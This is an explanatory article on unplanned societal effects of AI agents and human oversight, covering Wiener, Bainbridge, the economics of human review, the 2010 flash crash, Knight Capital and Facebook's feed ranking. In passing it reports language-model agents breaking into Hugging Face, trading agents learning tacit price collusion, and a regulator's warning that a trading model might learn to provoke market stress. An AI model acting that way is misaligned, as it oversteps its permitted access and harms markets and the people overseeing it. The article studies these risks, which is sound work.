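# Unintended societal effects of AI agents and the concern about losing human oversight

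## Unplanned effects, human oversight and forgone benefits: the concern explained

An AI agent, in the wide sense, is any algorithm that makes decisions or takes actions. This includes both a ten-line rule that sells shares when the price drops and a language-model agent, in which a large language model plans and carries out many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were language-model agents. AI agents rank news, score loan applications, set prices, inform parole decisions and steer cars. Their makers build them for a purpose and usually test whether they serve it, but it is much harder to test how they affect a society once millions of people live with them.

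The wide definition comes from *Machine behaviour*, a review published in *Nature* in April 2019 by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, a group of 23 that included computer scientists, economists, psychologists and biologists. The review describes a concern with three parts. Scholars in many fields were warning that agents' behaviour has broad effects on society, both good and bad, that the agents' creators did not anticipate. People also feared that humans would lose oversight of intelligent machines. Meanwhile, other researchers were describing the benefits of agents, which can support and improve human decisions. For these benefits, the review cites Daniel Kahneman and colleagues on the cost of inconsistent human judgement, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on judges' bail decisions.

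Forgone benefits are part of the concern because withholding an AI agent that would have improved a decision leaves somebody worse off. A policy that counts only the harms AI agents cause will miss this loss.

An unintended effect is a result, good or bad, that the makers of a system neither aimed for nor foresaw. A downstream effect appears in people or institutions after the system produces its output, often because other people or machines react to it. The two categories overlap. If a bank installs a credit-scoring program and some applicants go without loans as a result, that effect is downstream, but the bank expected it. If applicants then learn which habits raise the score and adjust their behavior until the score no longer predicts who repays, that effect is both downstream and unintended.

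The concern applies even if machines have no minds and bear no blame. Rahwan and colleagues make a comparison with a dog that bites someone. The owner is responsible, but it is still useful to study how dogs behave.

### Why makers fail to foresee the effects

One difficulty is that so many different algorithms now operate in society that their joint effect would be hard to study even if each one were simple. Effects that hardly matter in one person can also matter a great deal across a population. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of political misinformation, which does little when a few people see it but may do much more when it spreads through social media. Copying software increases the scale further, since a single update can change the behaviour of millions of driverless cars at once, whereas a bad driving instructor misleads a few dozen pupils.

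Most of the algorithms are not simple, either. The code that sets up a model and its training can be short, while the trained model is so complicated that the scientists who made it struggle to explain its outputs. Outsiders know even less, since companies tend to keep the code, the model and the training data secret, which often leaves only inputs and outputs for anyone else to observe. Publication of the code would help less than one might hope. Source code can be a poor guide to what a program will do once it interacts with the world and with other programs, and even a full mathematical description may be too long for a person to follow. (The review cites the 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem here, a proof that leaned on a computer to work through its cases.)

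Feedback also causes unplanned effects, and better engineering of the individual program does not remove it. An algorithm changes its environment and then runs in conditions that nobody tested. In predictive policing, for example, a program sends patrols to the districts with the most recorded crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol, and the new records lead the program to send patrols to the same districts again, a problem that a test on last year's data would not have revealed.

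Competition also produces unplanned effects. Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, asked four things about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves and how it evolved. Rahwan and colleagues apply these questions to machines and observe that computer scientists have worked mostly on mechanism and development. Function and evolution have had less attention, though many of the surprises come from them. For example, a driverless car that does not prioritise its passengers' safety may sell badly, so without regulation, cars that do will become the norm, whatever an individual engineer would have preferred.

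The review sorts this research into three scales. At the smallest scale, researchers examine a single machine, such as by checking whether a program that predicts reoffending behaves oddly on people unlike those in its training data. Comparing several machines under one condition also belongs at this scale. At the next scale, researchers study groups of machines. Robots that follow very simple local rules can form swarms, and trading programs can respond to one another before any human trader does, sometimes with a sudden collapse in prices that none of their makers intended. The largest scale covers humans and machines together, such as human drivers who share the road with driverless cars, or officials who follow an algorithm's advice and whose decisions then become training data for the same algorithm.

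This sorting matters for oversight because someone who checks a machine's outputs one at a time is watching only the smallest scale. Every output may pass the check when the harm comes only from their combined effect.

### Merton, Wiener and Samuel

The idea of unintended consequences is older than the electronic computer. According to Econlib, an online library of economics, the sociologist Robert K. Merton made the first full analysis of them in 1936, in an article titled "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton's causes include ignorance, error, and an interest in the immediate result so strong that people ignore later effects. Another is the feedback problem, in which a prediction changes the course of events it describes.

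Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), added that machines may act too fast for people to correct them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief, which he thought most people held, that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, so its owners can step in whenever they like. He conceded that humans may in principle eventually understand any machine they build. But machines act faster than people think, so the understanding needed to justify a correction may arrive after the machine has finished, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react.

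Wiener cited the checkers programs of his day. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. He also saw that an off switch is not enough to control a fast machine, because the operator may not know until too late that it should be stopped. Similarly, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because no signal reports where the limbs are. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

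Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any "intentions" it seems to show are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer set.

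Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their tone suggests. Samuel's denial that machines have purposes doesn't refute Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which has no will and causes trouble by doing what its owner told it to. Samuel's position on responsibility is stronger, and the 2019 review supports his view that the people behind a machine answer for the harm it does. His position looks weakest on "subsidiary" intentions, because the programmer of a program that learns sets the learning rule and the data, but the resulting behaviour can be something that nobody specified or would have approved.

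Neither Wiener nor Samuel changed his mind. When an interviewer asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand over people, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener replied that the danger was definitely there unless people took a realistic attitude. Two decades after the exchange, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and credited the computer with a very large contribution to human progress. Samuel also noted that Wiener had been relaxed about automation in 1952, partly because he expected computers to remain severely limited. Wiener had thought they would be unable to store and process information, which became their main use. The automatic factory, which he did expect, had still not fully arrived by 1981. A founder of the field thus misjudged the uses of computers in both directions, which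 is some evidence that no one should count on much foresight. Interest in Wiener's argument has since revived. *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, treats matching machine objectives to human values as the central problem of advanced AI. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, traces Russell's challenge to the field's basic assumptions back to Wiener's observations.

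### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Wiener worried that humans would be too slow to act, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, found problems even when they have time. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

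Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. Skill loss is the decline in a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken over part of it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Somebody who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become inexperienced again, and will find this out during an emergency, when the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never have developed.

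Operators who take over from an automatic system also lack knowledge of the current situation. She reported that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over in a hurry has no time for this.

Experiments on vigilance going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. More fundamentally, the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", as Bainbridge wrote. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and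 takes more into account, so the person cannot check in real time whether its decisions are correct.

Her remedies all have drawbacks. Operators can run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. A computer can make decisions using methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even where that is not the most efficient way to run the process. She saw no role for a human in responding to failures that unfold within seconds. In her view, that response has to be automatic and reliable, and if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She also concluded that the automated systems that need human help least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

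Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, and the half-hour limit concerns people watching displays. It may not apply to a doctor who reads one scan after another, or a judge who reads a file. The argument about unused skill applies more broadly, to any task where the machine does most of the work.

### Oversight, control and the benefits people miss

Human oversight is people's ability to monitor a system, understand what it does, and correct, override or stop it. An override is a human decision that differs from what the machine recommended or did. The definition lists these abilities separately because a person can have some without the others. For example, Wiener's factory owner can stop the machine but fails to monitor the stock, and Bainbridge's operator sees the alarm but no longer understands the plant.

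By most current definitions, people have lost control of an AI system that acts on its own if they have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down, according to Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They criticise writers on the subject for rarely explaining what control is before discussing its loss. Their own definition focuses on people's goals instead of the machine. People are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so still goes hungry.

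On this definition, control comes in degrees, and one group may keep it where another has lost it. People can lose some of it to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and the AI need not gain any control itself, because disruption is enough. Chin and colleagues therefore hold that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. The definition fits the bottle factory well, since the owner loses the business even though the off switch works. But it is broad enough to count a great many ordinary management failures as loss of control. The narrower definition is better at picking out the case that frightens people most, a system that nobody can stop.

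Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It produces errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine in response to such an alert and would only have reduced it to idle. This suggests that overseers' accounts of what they would do are unreliable. People can also trust automation too little. After an operator first sees an automatic system fail, trust drops sharply and recovers slowly, and in the meantime the operator may ignore good advice.

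Forgone benefit is the good that people miss when they leave a helpful system unused, use it late or wrongly overrule it. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat drew the underlying distinction in an essay on what is seen and what is not seen. According to Econlib's version, Bastiat held that a bad economist looks only at the visible effect of a policy, while a good one also counts the effects that take foresight to notice. A machine's error may have a victim and lead to an investigation and news coverage, but a patient whose doctor dismissed a machine's correct warning may never learn of it. Public debate about AI agents therefore has more examples of machine error than of forgone benefit to draw on, but that difference is little evidence of which kind of loss is larger.

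### A yardstick for human review

The most common form of oversight puts a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve or make each consequential decision. Whether this helps depends on a few quantities, and it is worth writing them down:

Net value per decision = e·c·H − (1−e)·w·B − k

Here e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and H is the harm avoided by each correction. The reviewer also overrides correct decisions at a rate w, and each of these wrong overrides loses a benefit B. The cost of the review itself, in wages and delay, is k. The formula starts with the harm avoided, then subtracts the benefit lost to wrong overrides (the forgone benefit) and the cost of the review.

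Reviewers whom most people would call good can still do net harm. In an invented example, a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers, who for simplicity work free of charge, catch 30 of the 50 errors but also override 5% of the 950 correct decisions, which spoils 47.5 of them on average. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the reviewers make the results worse, because the average number of correct decisions falls from 950 to 932.5.

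If a machine error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, catching 30 machine errors prevents 300 units of harm, while the wrong overrides cause 47.5, so review prevents 252.5 units overall. Review would still be worthwhile if it imposed a burden of up to about a quarter of a unit per decision. If it imposed no burden, it would break even when a machine error did about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong override (47.5 divided by 30).

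That tipping point moves as machines improve. The table uses the same hypothetical reviewers, who catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct decisions, and varies only the machine.

| Machine errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | How many times costlier a machine error must be for free review to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 8.3 |
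| 1 | 0.6 | 49.95 | 83 |

Reviewers who are useful alongside a mediocre machine can therefore do more harm than good alongside a better one, even if they are no worse at their work. If Bainbridge is right, they probably will get worse, because people stop looking for errors that are rare, and c then falls along with e. Review can still be justified when the stakes are very high, for example when a machine errs only once in a thousand times but each error kills someone.

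Reviewers can also check fewer decisions. Suppose, in the original example, that they see only the 100 decisions about which the machine is least certain, and that these include 30 of the 50 errors. At the same rates, they catch 18 errors and wrongly change 3.5 correct decisions, which is a net gain even if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. This works only if the machine's uncertainty predicts its errors well, and no human checks the 20 errors outside the selection.

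The quantities c and w both rise when the reviewer is more suspicious and fall when the reviewer is more trusting. At the extreme of automation bias, the reviewer approves everything, so c and w are zero, and the review only adds the cost k and gives the impression that somebody is checking. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer can tell the machine's errors from its correct decisions, which requires information the machine lacked or skill that has not faded.

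Measuring w is often the hardest part, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. A lender who overrules the machine and refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The formula also leaves out some reasons for involving a person, such as having someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, or who notices that the machine is solving the wrong problem and shuts it down permanently. It also treats each decision separately. When harm comes from many machines reacting to one another, each decision may be correct by the standard of the firm that made it, so e is close to zero and, according to the formula, a reviewer has nothing to catch.

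## Trading algorithms and the stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared (CNNMoney, 2010). The harm in this event, now usually called the flash crash, came from trading programs that each did roughly what their owners had set them to do.

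Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the report's executive summary along with press coverage.

### Twenty minutes of selling

Investors were nervous that morning because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and standing orders to buy E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

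At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* quotes a New York Times summary saying that officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital provided the algorithm and Waddell & Reed chose its settings. The settings targeted sales equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

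Many of the first contracts probably went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long. These firms accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44 to reduce their holdings. The E-Mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap E-Minis and sold shares or share funds at the same time, so the fall spread to the stock market.

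With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders began buying contracts and reselling them to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

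The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold some 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, so it must have sold the remaining 40,000 or so in about six minutes, at more than twice the earlier rate, while prices were climbing. The heavy selling therefore produced a crash only when buyers were missing.

### The safeguards that removed buyers

A second shortage of buyers developed in individual shares at about 2:45. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a deal. Some firms offered worse prices,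 and a significant number withdrew. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Each pause made sense for the firm that made it and put a human in charge. But the rest of the market kept running, and sell orders kept arriving. Many came from ordinary investors who had left stop-loss orders, instructions to sell automatically once a share falls to a set price. For some of these orders, the only prices available were "stub quotes", wildly unrealistic prices that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

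About 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. This helped the people who had sold for pennies, but the firms' worry about cancellation shows that a remedy applied afterwards can also discourage buyers during a crash.

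### How selling produced more selling

An algorithm that sells a fixed share of trading volume sells faster when trading is heavy and slower when it is thin. This seems cautious, since a busy market can usually absorb more sales, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around, which adds no lasting demand.

In an invented example, other investors trade a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and an algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. It sells 900 contracts in the first minute. If the buyers keep them, total volume for that minute is 10,900, and the algorithm sells 981 contracts in the second minute. If each of the 900 contracts instead changes hands 12 times within the first minute, they add 10,800 to the volume, bringing the total to 20,800, and the algorithm sells 1,872 contracts in the second minute.

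| Minute | Contracts sold if each changes hands once | 5 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |

If m is the number of times each contract changes hands, then:

Sales next minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + m × sales this minute)

Sales level off if 0.09 × m is less than 1, that is, if m is below about 11. Above that, sales grow every minute until the order is complete or somebody stops trading. Price is not in the formula because the algorithm ignored it, so a falling price did not slow the sale. The real m is unknown and surely varied from second to second.

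### Did any program malfunction?

The regulators' reconstruction explains the crash without any program malfunctioning. The fund's algorithm followed its volume target, high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and arbitrageurs kept prices in two markets aligned. Even the penny quotes met a formal duty. A firm that tested its own program on an earlier day's data would have missed the danger, because the other programs cannot react in such a test. Detecting it would have required studying the programs as a group, the middle of the three scales on which Rahwan and colleagues sort research on machines.

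The best evidence on the high-frequency traders comes from *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had transaction records for all of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-Mini from 3 to 6 May. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding only small positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second, and tested whether the relationship shifted during the crash.

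High-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded while prices fell, but market makers did. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and market makers never held more than 1,500. These limits were adequate on an ordinary day but very small compared with a sale of 75,000 contracts.

High-frequency traders' ordinary behaviour also harmed slower traders. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 34% of the sales that hit standing buy orders at the best price. Their share was 55% among the last 100 contracts before that price dropped, because they were quick to take the remaining orders at a price that was about to disappear. They did much the same on 6 May, so a supervisor looking for unusual conduct would probably have found little. Kirilenko and colleagues do not infer causation from their regressions,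 since prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

### The dispute over the cause

Early in their investigation, the regulators thought the fall in the E-Mini might have been a result of the turmoil, not its trigger, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Their final report put much more weight on the fund's sale. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the sale was a genuine hedge, that it made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the exchange's safeguards had worked as designed.

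Much of the day's volume was reselling, so it is a poor comparison for the fund's sales. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those building positions bought only about 50,000. The fund's algorithm accounted for about 35,000 of the contracts sold, which is more than the difference between the two. Without those sales, buying might have matched selling, although some of the buyers presumably came only because the price had dropped.

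Sources also disagree about how the algorithm traded. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the algorithm never sent orders that would execute immediately. If so, it waited for buyers and did not push the price down directly. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite their study against Nanex's claim.

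High-frequency traders are partly blamed for the crash in some accounts. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 draft of their paper that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

Five years later, US prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow Airport in London, of playing a part in the crash. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to trade. Sarao allegedly made $40 million this way, according to Peterson (2015) in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”*. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, according to Dechert (2020), the law firm that defended him. He had faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years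 in prison, but in January 2020 a judge in Chicago gave him a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for no prison time beyond the four months he had spent in a London jail, because he had helped them identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but not that his spoofing caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the day's trading millisecond by millisecond in *The Flash Crash* and judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders were responsible, as Fortune (2016) reported. The most convincing explanation seems to be the combination of a large sale that ignored price and a market already short of buyers. These could have caused the crash without Sarao, though his fake sell orders may have made other traders a little more reluctant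 to buy.

### Knight Capital: a real malfunction

On 1 August 2012, a program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital malfunctioned. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in its order router, the system that sends orders to exchanges, but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on the router's eight servers but missed one. The new software reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, so orders carrying that flag activated the old function on the missed server, which kept sending orders indefinitely because the counter no longer stopped it.

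With this code, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

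Human oversight failed here even though the error was obvious. From about 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could stop orders. The firm's monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when volume was high.

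Technicians then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The case closely fits Wiener's warning that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, although the staff did not need to understand the fault to disconnect the router.

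The two cases need different remedies. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented its loss by having a second technician check the installation, or by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Neither check would have prevented the flash crash, because every firm's orders would have passed both.

### How circuit breakers use human judgement

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. The one that stopped the E-Mini's fall, which CME calls Stop Logic, triggers when a cascade of stop orders would carry the price outside a set range. The E-Mini's range was 6 index points in either direction, or about 0.6% at that day's low of 1,056. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day.

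People had chosen the price range and the length of the pause beforehand, so nobody at the exchange had to decide at 2:45:28 that the price was wrong. This fits Bainbridge's view that the response to a failure unfolding within seconds must be automatic. A pause also works without a diagnosis, which avoids the difficulty Knight's technicians faced. It stops everyone at once, whereas a firm that pauses alone leaves the market with one fewer buyer.

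The pause lasted only five seconds, hardly enough time for a person to think, but some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. No one can know what would have happened without it. An advisory committee to the regulators judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A fixed rule applies to justified price falls as well as mistaken ones, so it will sometimes delay trades that should go ahead. Whoever sets the range has to weigh the benefit lost through these delays against the damage from a crash that continues.

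Regulators extended the approach after the crash. The SEC introduced circuit breakers for all stocks in the S&P 500, and in November 2010 it adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset limits. Knight was subject to this rule in 2012 and had certified its own processes, so written limits are not enough. Sudden swings also continued, and Kirilenko and colleagues point to a similar event in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014.

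### What slower trading would cost

Banning trading algorithms would have prevented both disasters, but investors would have had less liquidity on ordinary days. Liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price. The standard evidence for this loss is *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011). One measure of liquidity is the spread, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling, and trading is cheaper when it is narrower.

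Algorithmic trading and liquidity had both grown for years, but this did not show that one caused the other. To test for a causal effect, the researchers used a change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. Staff called specialists had been updating the best quoted prices by hand. The exchange automated these updates, which gave algorithms faster information, and it did so at different times for different stocks. The researchers could therefore compare stocks that had already switched with stocks that had not.

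More algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large stocks. In an earlier draft of the paper, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007) found no significant effect for smaller stocks, possibly because the method was too weak to detect one. They also found, to their surprise, that the firms supplying liquidity earned more, so investors did not receive the whole gain. Crossing half the spread on the largest stocks cost an average of 1.68 cents a share between 2001 and 2005, or $16.80 on 1,000 shares, but even a modest cut adds up across a whole market.

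This evidence concerns normal trading several years before the crash, so it does not show that algorithms will supply liquidity in an emergency. On 6 May, many of them withdrew it. But the evidence is still a reason to keep the algorithms and limit what they can do in a crisis, which is roughly what regulators chose.

### Trading agents that learn

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had chosen, and Waddell & Reed could have picked an algorithm that took account of price. In reinforcement learning, a program develops its own strategy by learning through trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) put such programs into a simulated market, where the programs kept their profits above the competitive level, as a cartel would, without any agreement or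 communication.

Language-model agents raise a related problem. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market with such agents and found that they stuck to the strategies in their instructions. But if many firms build agents on the same model, similar instructions could lead the agents to trade the same way at the same time. Both studies are simulations, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

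In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use in finance and lacked good data. A circuit breaker would halt a sudden fall whether or not the programs behind it had learned their strategies, but it would not stop programs that learned to keep prices slightly unfair, because prices would never move far enough to trigger it.

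## Algorithms that rank social media feeds

If the order of posts in a social media feed makes people angrier at one another, it does so slowly, and the effect is hard to distinguish from everything else going on in politics. Feeds therefore give no signal like the one in the market crash of 2010, which an automatic pause could stop because a crashing price is visible within seconds.

Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking. Software predicts what each user will do with each post and puts the posts most likely to get a reaction at the top. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In its simplest form, such a system multiplies the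 chance of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The algorithm then sorts the posts by score. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the chances, which differ from user to user. The company chooses the weights, which set how much a comment counts compared with a like.

In a hypothetical example, a user may see a friend's holiday photo or a politician's attack on an opponent. A like counts for 1 point, and only the weight of a comment changes.

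| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Political attack | 5% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The photo ranks above the political attack when a comment counts for less than 7.5 likes, and below it when a comment counts for more. The attack can rank first without anyone at the company wanting more political attacks. The score doesn't depend on whether the comments are friendly or furious.

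### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a change of this kind in January 2018. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) describes the company's aim as a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". The system would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

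Facebook also had a business motive for the change. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that the company feared users might eventually leave. To measure the change's success, Facebook gave a like one point, a reshare without text five points and a significant comment 30 points, then multiplied these points by amounts that depended on how the two people were connected.

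Some of this worked. People spent less time on the platform, as Facebook had predicted, and the fall in comments slowed. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances.

But people also comment on posts they hate. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race, while pieces on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took up the complaint in their own memos, and concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material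 was giving angry voices more reach.

Political parties also adapted. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that Facebook's ranking change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their tone. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the change, so it is weak evidence about the effect of ranking.

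If the parties are right, the ranking created the same type of feedback as in predictive policing, because it changed what people wrote and then ranked their new posts. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had grown so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

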